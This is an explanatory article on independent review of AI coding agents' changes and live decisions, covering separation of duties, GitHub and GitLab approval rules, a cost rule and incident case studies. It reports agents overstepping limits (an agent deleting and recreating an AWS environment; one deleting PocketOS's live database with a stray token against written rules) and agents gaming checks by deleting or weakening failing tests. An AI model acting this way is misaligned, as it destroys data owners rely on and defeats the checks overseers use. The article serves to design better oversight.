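# Independent review of AI agents' code changes and live decisions before they take effect

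## How a change or decision reaches a live system, and where review comes in

Independent review means that someone or something other than the author checks a piece of work. The reviewer must have had no part in producing the work, the author must have no power to overrule the verdict, and the two should not be prone to the same mistakes. Software teams and banks built procedures around this idea long before AI. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools, for instance by editing files or running commands. They now produce work faster than people can check it, which has made independent review pressing again.

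Some of that work consists of changes, which are proposed edits to a codebase (the source code from which an organisation builds its software). The rest consists of live decisions, which an AI system makes in a working service with real effects, such as refusing an insurance claim. Changes and live decisions take effect by different routes, and the tools for stopping them beforehand are much better for code changes.

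### From task to live code

Suppose an online shop's software refunds the full price of returned goods even when the customer paid part of it with a voucher. A developer assigns the fix to a coding agent. On GitHub, a platform where many organisations keep their code, that agent could be Copilot cloud agent. GitHub documents what the agent can and cannot do at each step.

Copilot starts by creating a branch, a separate line of development where edits do not affect the main version of the code. It can write only to that branch. It corrects the refund calculation there and opens a pull request, a request to bring the branch's edits into the main version. (Meta's engineers call this a diff. Elsewhere, the word usually means the line-by-line comparison of old and new code that a reviewer reads.) The pull request starts as a draft, which Copilot cannot mark as ready for review.

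Next, automated tests run the new code on known cases and report wrong answers. For example, a test might return a £50 coat bought with a £10 voucher and check that the refund is £40. By default, GitHub doesn't run a project's automated workflows on a Copilot pull request until a person with write access allows it. Copilot also scans its own code for security faults, vulnerable dependencies and exposed passwords or keys, and submits the code to Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer.

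Then a colleague reads the diff, comments on it and perhaps asks for corrections. If satisfied, the colleague records an approval, which lets the work proceed. A favourable comment does not count as approval. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a repository can automatically cancel an approval when someone pushes new code to the branch afterwards, so that nobody can get approval for one version and merge another.

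Merging folds the branch into the main version. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with push access can merge a change, or the platform can merge it automatically once it meets every requirement. Copilot cannot merge its own pull request.

Merged code is not live until deployment puts it on the machines that customers use, often in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers there use canary releases, which expose a new version to a small part of the system before the rest, and then watch logs and other measurements for trouble. If something breaks, they roll the service back to an earlier version. The matching step in the codebase is a revert, which on GitHub is a new pull request that undoes the original merge, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*. Meta and Anthropic both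 track their revert rate, the share of merged changes they later undo, as a sign of whether their checks are working.

Reverting a change restores only the code. If the agent's correction is itself faulty and underpays four hundred customers before anyone notices, the shop can go back to its old software, but those customers will still be owed money.

### The same path for a live decision

The shop might also use another agent for customer service. A customer writes that her coat arrived torn and asks for a refund, and her message becomes the agent's task. The agent has a tool that issues refunds in the real payment system, so there is no branch. There is also no pull request, so nobody sees the before and after side by side. The closest equivalent is a log entry with the customer's message, the refund amount and any reasons the agent gave.

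The shop should test the agent in advance on a few hundred old cases, but those tests measure how well it does in general. They can't establish the right decision for this coat, which depends on whether the coat was torn and how generously the shop interprets its own policy.

Approval, merge and deployment then happen in one tool call. On GitHub, an administrator can require approval by switching on a setting, but the shop has to build its own step that holds the refund, shows it to a person and waits for a decision. Monitoring is also weaker because the obvious signal is complaints, and customers may complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but will not when it wrongly pays one.

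The shop can pay a refused customer later, if she has not given up and gone elsewhere, and it can try to recover a mistaken payment, but it cannot revert either decision the way it would revert a code change. Some live decisions are easier to reverse. For example, an agent that rolls back a release can usually put it out again. But a decision about a person often has consequences before anyone looks at it.

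Athena Intel's *Knowledge workers don't have GitHub* (2026) draws the same contrast for office work in general, claiming that engineers can inspect and undo what an agent does, while an analyst's spreadsheet or an auditor's working paper has no history, no record of who made each change and no way to undo it. Athena sells a remedy, and the claim is too sweeping, since banks keep ledgers and ordinary office software keeps old versions. Still, the contrast seems broadly right, because teams that review refunds mostly have nothing like the review tools that have been built for code over twenty years.

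### Nobody approves their own work

All these gates apply a rule older than software, which accountants call separation of duties and banks often call the four-eyes rule. *SoD*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not be able to prepare one. An organisation can enforce this through fixed roles that no one may combine, or at the moment of action. The two-person rule is enforced at the moment of action, when any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the second.

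Barings, a London bank more than 230 years old, failed in 1995 for lack of independent review. Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of its Singapore futures business and also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. He could therefore trade without authority and hide the results. According to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the UK Parliament, the hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million a year later, and reached £827 million by the collapse. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings did not act on the advice.

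The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) includes clear segregation of duties among the five lessons for management it takes from the official inquiry. Barings lacked that separation, and its managers in London also sent Singapore large sums without checking what the money was for and did not question extraordinary profits from trading that they believed carried almost no risk. A separate reviewer would have helped only if they had examined the transfers and profits.

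For software, SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry standard for the integrity of code, turns the principle into a technical requirement. At its highest level, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, which the system lets people alter only under set rules. They must agree to the final version, including anything the author added during review. The standard defines a trusted person as a human, so, read strictly, it requires two human reviewers for a change that an agent uploads but one for a change that a trusted colleague uploads. An organisation may grant a "trusted robot" a standing exception, and the standard gives Dependabot, a program that updates outside components, as an example. That exception is easier to justify for a program with one narrow, predictable job than for an agent that will attempt whatever anyone asks of it.

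GitHub treats the person behind an agent's pull request as an author, so that person cannot approve it. This applies to whoever asked Copilot for the pull request or, if a scheduled automation opened it, whoever set up the automation. Without this rule, a developer could get around separation of duties by having an agent write the code and then approving it.

### What review is for

Finding faults is the obvious purpose of code review and was its original one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan described inspections with assigned roles, a preparation stage and a meeting. Fagan reported that these inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing. Later teams found the meetings slow and moved to email, then to web tools. GitHub's launch in 2008 made the pull request popular.

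The lighter form of review seems to find fewer faults than its reputation suggests. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) collects the older measurements. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft, 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned improvements to code that already worked. Another team found that about 15% of comments concerned possible defects and at least half concerned maintainability. These are counts of comments, however, and one comment can stop a serious failure. There is also contrary evidence from a study of three open-source projects, in which components whose changes had drawn little participation from reviewers had more defects after release.

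Review also spreads knowledge. A reviewer learns how a part of the system works and why it changed, and a newcomer learns the team's habits from the comments. When the author leaves, someone else can still repair the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers and team awareness alongside detecting defects.

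The last purpose of review is to make someone accountable. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) asked developers how they expect code review to change. It describes review as a way to distribute responsibility within a team, and adds that a tool that takes over part of the judging cannot bear responsibility. Some respondents expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code for this reason, and mentioned legal exposure.

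*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, and that humans should step in only when an agent is unsure or a change crosses a set threshold of risk. Whether agents can replace people in finding faults can be measured, and the results may well favour the agents. But a company can't discipline an agent or call it to explain itself to a regulator, so a person or an organisation still has to be accountable for the result, however well the agent reads the code.

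### Why agents strain it

Review by colleagues depends on people reading code roughly as fast as it is written. Adams and colleagues report that Meta kept this balance until recently. Then, within a year, lines per human-landed change (one that a person merged) rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer to agents. If both figures held for the same changes, each developer would be sending colleagues about three times as many lines to read as a year before. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta has responded with a system that reviews low-risk changes automatically.

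The rise at Anthropic is steeper. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that daily changes to the company's monorepo, the single repository that holds most of its code, went from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. People cannot read code at that rate. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* (2026), the engineers who built the company's new version-control system now review the intent of each change instead of reading it line by line. The order of the stages has also shifted, since thousands of changes now merge in parallel and the company concentrates its automated testing between merge and deployment.

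Anthropic sells coding agents and is not a typical employer of programmers, and a count of merges doesn't measure their size. Growth elsewhere looks milder. *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (GitLab, 2026) reports that code pushes on GitLab.com, a rival to GitHub, rose 50% over a year and automated build-and-test runs rose 40%. Even at that rate, a team that had enough time to review everything a year ago would now need 50% more.

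AI-written changes are hard to review for reasons besides their volume. A reviewer who knows the author can guess the author's reasoning and which alternatives they weighed. Reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written pull requests lack this context, so before engaging they ask for proof that the code works, a narrower scope and a named human owner. Reviewers also lose the chance to teach, because an explanation that would have helped a junior colleague is wasted on an agent. And when a change looks tidy and passes its tests, a tired reviewer is tempted to approve it. *The End of Code Review* calls this a rubber stamp and concludes that pairing AI authors with human reviewers is a dead end.

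### Who wrote it, who checked it, who may let it through

People often treat these questions as one, but the answers can differ when an agent writes the code. For example, GitHub records Copilot as the author of its commits (the saved edits that make up a branch) and the developer who assigned the task as co-author. If that developer then reads the code carefully, it is unclear whether this counts as independent review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public projects, against a comparable 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author.

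In their data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But this figure also doesn't show whether the reviewer was someone other than the person using the agent.

The ability to check a change is also separate from the power to let it through. A repository administrator on GitHub can merge a change that nobody has approved. For a long time, Copilot code review could find faults in a change but had no control over whether it merged. Administrators can now let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals, though this setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

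Farrag and Saber point out that an approval records that a party with authority accepted the change, but not what that party understood. It therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the change. They compared the documentation of four coding agents with the suppliers' terms of service. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes the product evaluating them itself and recording the outcome as an approval. Nothing in the documents they collected would show afterwards that the user had done the checking the terms require.

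The gap is even wider in the case of the torn coat. The agent made the decision and nobody checked it. Whoever connected the agent to the payment system months earlier had given it permission for every future customer, very likely without thinking of that as an approval.

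## Deciding which outputs must wait for review

The shop could make every refund wait for a person, but then the agent would save it little work. In practice, organisations hold only some outputs for review. Which ones they should hold depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of it a reviewer could prevent by checking first.

### Five tests for an output

The most important test is whether anyone can undo the output. A typing mistake on a help page takes a minute to correct, but nobody can recall an email once the customer has read it. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, an organisation could hold every irreversible action for review and still let about 99% of its agents'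 actions proceed without it. However, Claude judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps, as when an agent exports a customer list and later posts it on a public page.

Whether an output must wait for review also depends on how many people or systems it affects, which engineers call its blast radius. A refund affects one customer, while an edit to the refund policy that the agent consults affects everyone who later asks for a refund.

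An organisation should also consider how soon it would notice a fault. If a change breaks the checkout page, complaints arrive within minutes, but if an agent pays refunds it should have refused, the losses may go unnoticed for months. Being able to recover each payment in principle is little help if the errors continue that long.

An agent sometimes does more than its task requires. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a spelling mistake and it also edits the login code. That edit may well be an improvement, but nobody asked for it, so nobody has considered whether it is safe. A simple software check can catch the obvious cases by comparing the files and tools the agent used with those the task needed.

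Finally, an output should wait for review if it alters the checks themselves. An agent told to make a failing test pass can delete the test instead. It can also loosen an approval rule or switch off an alarm. Such a change does more damage than its size suggests because it also lets later faults through. Adams and colleagues report that Meta doesn't let an automated job merge its own changes if the job has "test" in its name, so that nothing rewrites the company's test infrastructure without human review.

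An output can be held for review if it either goes beyond the task or alters the checks. How easily an output can be reversed, how much it affects and how quickly a problem would be detected have to be weighed together, and simple arithmetic helps.

### The cost rule

An organisation should review an output before it takes effect when

p × r × L > c + w

Here p is the chance that the output contains a serious fault, and r is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault if there is one. L is the loss the organisation avoids by catching the fault before the output takes effect rather than after. The cost of the reviewer's time is c, and the cost of the delay is w.

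L is easy to overestimate because it is usually smaller than the total harm the fault could do. Quick detection and reversibility both reduce it. If a bad release would cost $1 million over a week, but the company's monitoring would catch it within an hour, after $10,000 of damage, then L is $10,000.

The left side is the average saving from reviewing first. If the organisation would otherwise carry out the same review afterwards, it incurs c either way and only needs to compare the saving with w.

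The table applies the rule to a documentation fix and to a database migration, which changes how a database stores its records and can corrupt or destroy them. The last row repeats the migration with a catch rate of 13.6%, which was measured in human approvers.

| Output | p | r | L | p × r × L | c + w | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation fix | 2% | 50% | $50 | $0.50 | $20 | No |
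| Database migration | 1% | 50% | $500,000 | $2,500 | $150 | Yes |
| Same migration, weaker reviewer | 1% | 13.6% | $500,000 | $680 | $150 | Yes |

The documentation fix is twice as likely to be faulty as the migration, but even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 on it. The migration is worth reviewing if the reviewer catches more than 3% of serious faults.

The migration still isn't safe, because with r at 13.6%, faults that get past the reviewer cost an average of $4,320 per migration. The team would probably gain more by reducing L, for instance by rehearsing the migration on a copy of the data and keeping a backup that it has tried restoring.

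Organisations can estimate c from salaries and see part of w in their own records. For example, Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the 75th-percentile time to approval (the wait that the slowest quarter of changes exceed) was 6 to 16 times shorter with AI approval than with usual approval. Few organisations know r. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that draw substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it added an AI reviewer. This suggests that people were missing a good deal, but it doesn't give r, since nobody knows how many of those pull requests had serious faults.

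Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined all production incidents, which are failures in live systems that Meta traces to particular changes. The experts deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that a human reviewer would not have caught them, r was close to zero for those faults. But the sample leaves out faults that reviewers stopped, because those never became incidents.

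### Where the rule fails

Applying the rule requires a value for p, and nobody has one for the most dangerous outputs. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, let 671 low-risk changes to its largest repository merge without human review and later reverted none of them. This is good evidence about low-risk changes, but it is statistically compatible with a revert rate as high as 0.6%. If the database migration had a serious fault 0.6% of the time, reviewing it first would still save $1,500 on average, ten times the cost of the review. To justify skipping that review, p would have to be below 0.06%. By the same statistical method, establishing that would take about 6,400 migrations in a row without a serious fault, more than most companies will ever carry out.

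Averages are also a poor guide to rare, extreme losses. Suppose a change has one chance in 100,000 of destroying a company worth $20 million. A reviewer who catches half of such faults would save $100 on average, so if the review costs $150, the rule would allow the change to take effect without it. An insurer covering thousands of such companies could accept that risk, but the owners of a single company can't, because after the loss they would have no later savings to offset it. It seems sensible to hold for review any output that could plausibly cause a loss the organisation would not survive, even when the review costs more than it saves on average.

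The harm may also fall on outsiders. The organisation pays the reviewer and accepts the delay, while a customer whose claim an agent wrongly refuses bears most of the loss. An organisation that counts only its own losses will therefore review too little. It can correct for this by including other people's losses in L, but it has little incentive to do so. This is one reason the law requires companies to offer human review of some decisions.

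### Approval, delay, deferred review and sampling

Holding an output until someone approves it is the strictest arrangement. If the reviewer is ill or busy, the output stays on hold. This protects against harm but makes w large, so it suits outputs that are hard to undo.

A less demanding arrangement is to announce the output, wait for a set time and let it take effect unless a person objects. When a change from an automated source passes Meta's checks, it merges after a delay that teams can adjust, and a person can reject it in the meantime. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, applies a similar idea to deletion. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), when a program asks it to delete a volume (the storage that holds a database), the data now stays recoverable for 48 hours. A delay takes little of anyone's time, but it helps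 only if someone hears about the output and has enough time to respond, which is unlikely if the delay is half an hour at three in the morning.

People who work alongside an agent can also stop it partway through a task. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, without having to approve each action. That is reasonable for long tasks with many small steps, but people can't interrupt an action that finishes in seconds.

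With deferred review, the output takes effect at once and a person checks it later. Meta lets engineers release some of their own low-risk changes this way after automated checks. Deferred review suits faults that are easy to repair but hard to notice, because the review limits how long they last. But checking live work can feel less urgent than checking work that is waiting for approval, so the queue can grow and faults can last longer.

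Sampling means checking a random share of outputs. It prevents very little harm directly, because a team that reads 2% of an agent's refunds can expect to find at most 2% of the wrong ones. But it takes less work than any other way of estimating the error rate, p. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month and 3% are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about six errors, enough for the shop to see that it has a problem. The sample has to be random because a team that relied on complaints would miss the refunds that the agent wrongly paid.

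An organisation can combine all of these. The shop might require approval for refunds above £200, hold price changes for an hour, review edits to its help pages the next day and check a sample of the smaller refunds.

### Amazon's outages

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that shows customers what they are spending. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

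Amazon rejected this account on its corporate website. It blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

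The two sides disagree about what to call the cause, but on either account, one engineer's permissions were enough to delete a live environment without a colleague seeing the plan. By the tests above, the deletion should have waited for review. Its reach was small and a dead service is easy to notice, but undoing it took 13 hours, and a colleague could have checked the plan in a few minutes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the same accident could indeed happen with any tool, that is the right remedy, because it applies whether a person or an AI agent is acting.

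The outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 did far more damage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out or see prices. According to *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety), the 2 March outage reportedly lost 120,000 orders and the 5 March outage another 6.3 million. At $5 of profit per order, even the smaller outage would cost $600,000, more than the loss assumed for the migration in the table.

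The extent of AI's responsibility is disputed here too. According to Financial Times reporting that Roytburg cites, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

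The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* then reported, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) also quotes the company's denial that junior and mid-level engineers needed such sign-off. Nobody has published the text of the rule, so it may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped or a misreading of an email.

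Canadian Occupational Safety, drawing on internal documents reported by several outlets, describes another measure, a 90-day period of stricter review for about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers who change these systems need extra approvals and must document their changes more fully. Because the stricter review depends on whether a system directly affects shoppers, it applies equally to code written by an agent, code written by a person, and the decision of an engineer who trusted bad advice. The reported sign-off rule would have caught that last case only if the engineer had considered a tip from an AI tool to be AI assistance and declared it.

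### The deleted database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how it happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. This required a token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed software to delete anything in the account. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone, along with the backups that Railway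 kept in the same volume.

The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the essentials. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but the token was valid, so Railway's API carried out the command immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended that window to deletions made through the API.

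This deletion clearly fails the tests. It went beyond the task, it affected every PocketOS customer, and nobody could undo a deletion made by that route. Only the quick detection counted in its favour. Crane was contacting Railway's managers within ten minutes, which didn't help because the deletion couldn't be undone, but would have been soon enough if there had been a 48-hour window to reverse it. A delay would therefore have worked almost as well here as prior approval, and been much less burdensome. The cost rule would have been least reliable here, since much of the harm fell on rental firms that had no part in choosing the agent or the host.

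PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, including one against destructive commands that nobody had requested, but the agent broke them. A requirement to wait therefore has to be enforced where the agent can't bypass it, such as in a token's permissions or in the service that carries out the command. Crane wants deletions to need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would not achieve this, because an agent can type the name too. Confirming through a message to a phone that the agent can't access would be much better.

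### Whether AI authorship should trigger review

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a live database through the same command. In a support request, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer reports deleting the wrong one of two conflicting volumes. A Railway employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The customer describes the mistake as their own. If a person did make it, a rule that held only agents' deletions would not have helped, but a delay on all deletions would have protected both companies.

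There are still reasons to review agents' work more strictly than people's. *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a director at a software firm, argues that if a junior engineer needs a senior's approval to release code, an AI should face an even tougher standard. Abdelwahab observes that agents often don't distinguish a live system from a test copy, and that after a mistake they tend to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. These seem to me the best arguments for requiring review because an agent produced the output, and they apply most strongly to agents with direct access to live systems.

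For code, AI authorship no longer does much to separate changes that must wait for review from those that need not. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. At that level, a rule to review all AI-written code is close to a rule to review all code. The label is also unreliable. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people use AI help in changes that Meta counts as human-written. And if declaring AI help means a longer wait, some engineers will stop declaring it.

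The evidence that AI-written changes are riskier is weaker than headlines suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not seen mistakes occur more often with AI tools, though it sells such tools. The most informative figures come from *30 to 70 PRs a Day* by Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, while the share of its new code written by AI rose from almost none to at least 82.6%. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, which suggests that the chance of an incident per change stayed about the same. Honeycomb also took steps to keep its systems stable during that time, so the result may not hold for a team that uses agents without similar precautions.

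Some organisations combine the two triggers. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. But if a change to the payment system is risky enough to need a senior engineer's review when an AI helped write it, it probably needs the same review when a person wrote it alone. Vercel requires a person's approval for high-risk changes and lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk ones. Similarly, people on Anthropic's Claude Code team still review critical changes by hand, while automated review increasingly handles the product's outer layers, according to a conversation that the programmer Simon Willison published.

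In a blog post about audit controls, Randall argues that the purpose of approval was always to have an accountable person vouch for a change, and that people confused this with authorship because the two went together for decades. That seems right, but a reviewer can still learn something about p from who or what made the change. A new agent deserves closer review than one that has made the same kind of edit a thousand times without trouble, and the same is true of a new employee. An organisation can hold all of a new agent's output for review, count the faults, and relax the rule for the kinds of work the agent does well. Even then, a good record at correcting help pages doesn't justify letting the agent delete a database without review.

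## Protecting the code that always needs a named reviewer

An organisation can decide in advance that changes to certain files take effect only after a particular person or team has approved them. For example, a change to the code that pays refunds should go to someone who knows how refunds work, whether a person or an agent wrote the change. The organisation has to list these files, set its code platform to require the approvals, and give its agents accounts that can't bypass them.

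### Drawing up the list

The files that define the review rules should go on the list first, because the protection of every other file depends on them. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS names the person or team responsible for each part of a repository (its code owner). If an agent deletes a line from it while tidying up, customers will notice nothing, but once the edit merges, the files that line covered may have no owner, and later changes to them will need only an ordinary approval. GitHub's *About code owners* advises registering an owner for CODEOWNERS itself or for the whole `.github` directory. Covering the directory is safer because it also holds the workflow files that run the tests.

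Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are almost as important. Agents read these text files before starting a task. In its guidance for large companies, GitHub recommends human review of every change to these files and to the settings for MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to outside tools. GitLab requires a dedicated review whenever anyone edits the instruction files in its own main repository, because a mistake affects every contributor's agent at once. Some of those files also instruct GitLab's AI reviewer, so one bad edit could make agents both write and review code less well.

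Build and deployment files come next. Agents sometimes weaken the tests that their code fails, so GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* tells reviewers to check workflow files and test settings before any other code, and to block any change that weakens the tests until someone justifies it. Build files also often handle secrets, such as passwords and keys. The secrets themselves shouldn't be in the repository, but the files that determine which programs receive them should be on the list.

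The remaining entries are easier to recognise:

- Login and permissions code, where one error can expose every account.
- Payments code, where errors cost money that may be hard to recover.
- Database migrations.
- Infrastructure files, which describe servers, networks and databases. Deleting a few lines can delete the database they describe.
- Audit logging code, which records who did what. If it fails, nobody may notice until they need the record.

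Each entry delays some changes, so the list should be short. An organisation can test a draft list against the changes it merged over the past three months. If a team of three would have had to approve half of them, either the list is too long or the team is too small. The organisation should also check that the list includes the files behind its recent incidents.

### Enforcing the list on GitHub

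An administrator starts by creating a ruleset, a group of rules for chosen branches, and applying it to the main version of the code. Rulesets are free for public repositories but require a paid plan for private ones. The ruleset should require a pull request, at least one approval and passing tests, and should block force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. It is easy to miss the setting that specifies which app's test reports count. Without it, any person or program with write access can report that a test has passed, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

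Each line of the CODEOWNERS file contains a path followed by its owners, and GitHub requests a review from those owners when a pull request changes a matching file. Their approval is mandatory only if an administrator turns on that requirement. GitHub reads the file from the branch the change would merge into, so a pull request cannot alter its own list of reviewers.

When several lines match the same file, GitHub applies only the last one, so the general line has to come before the specific ones. Microsoft's training material *Examples of implementing PR governance* gets this wrong. Its sample file assigns the security, workflow and infrastructure directories to specialist teams, then ends with a line that assigns everything to the core team. That last line overrides the others, so the specialist teams own nothing.

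Another weakness of CODEOWNERS is that approval from any one owner is enough. If a line names both the payments team and the security team, either can approve the change alone. In November 2025, GitHub introduced a rule that lets an administrator require a set number of approvals from a particular team for particular files. A ruleset can name up to 15 teams and require up to 10 approvals from each, so a change can require approval from both payments and security. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two security reviews for any change to login code. The rule is part of the repository's settings, so no pull request can edit it. It works only in repositories owned by an organisation, and GitHub still recommends CODEOWNERS for recording who is responsible for what.

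The ruleset should also dismiss outdated approvals. GitHub records the diff when someone approves it and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. Under a looser setting, someone other than the last person who pushed code must approve the final version, but earlier approvals still count. Suppose a security engineer approves a change to the login code, the agent then pushes another edit, and a colleague who works on the marketing site approves that edit. Under the looser setting, the change can merge even though no security engineer has seen the final version.

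GitHub says dismissal is safer for anyone worried about unapproved content being added to an approved pull request. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires both settings but leaves code owner review optional. Dismissal creates extra work because an approval can also lapse when a related change merges first and alters the diff.

A reviewer who objects can block the merge by formally requesting changes. But if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can normally dismiss the objection. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting, added in July, that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams or apps.

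Finally, each ruleset has a bypass list of those who may ignore it. An ordinary bypass requires a deliberate step and leaves a prominent entry in the audit log. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced exemptions, which skip the rules silently and are meant for trusted automation that makes many changes. Exemptions are a poor choice for protected code because nobody is alerted when an exempt program goes wrong.

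Bypass lists tend to grow. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, tells customers to add its app to the bypass list of every ruleset on their deployment branch if they want the app to merge changes automatically. Entries can also remain after they are no longer needed. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) offered a way to exempt Copilot from rules it couldn't follow, such as a requirement to sign commits to prove where they came from. Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), so an exemption granted for that reason can be removed.

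### GitLab's approval policies

GitLab also has code owners, and GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration* shows how to require several approvals for one group of files. GitLab's top plan adds approval policies based on what automated scans find in a change, whichever files it touches. For instance, if an edit to an ordinary file introduces a critical security flaw, a policy can require a security engineer to approve the merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). GitHub's scanning rule blocks the merge when a scan finds a severe enough flaw, while GitLab's lets a named person accept the risk. A policy that looks only for new flaws will then ignore the accepted flaw in later changes.

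According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, a change needs approval by default if a required scan produces no report, so removing the scan doesn't avoid the approval requirement. But GitLab does not verify that a report is authentic, which is another reason to protect the files that run the scans.

The policies can also stop authors from approving their own work and cancel approvals when new code arrives. These two settings take effect only when the scan finds that a merge request violates the policy, so a team that wants them for every change should also turn them on in the project's own settings.

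### Accounts for agents

All these rules depend on telling accounts apart, so an agent needs its own account. Agents that run on a developer's computer often don't have one. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes how Claude Code uses the name and email address in the developer's local settings, so git, the version-control program, attributes all of Claude Code's commits to the developer.

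An agent that can also use the developer's GitHub login creates a worse problem than a misleading record, because it has all the developer's permissions. If the developer is on the payments team, the agent's approval of a colleague's change counts as the team's approval. If the developer is an administrator, the agent can edit the rules.

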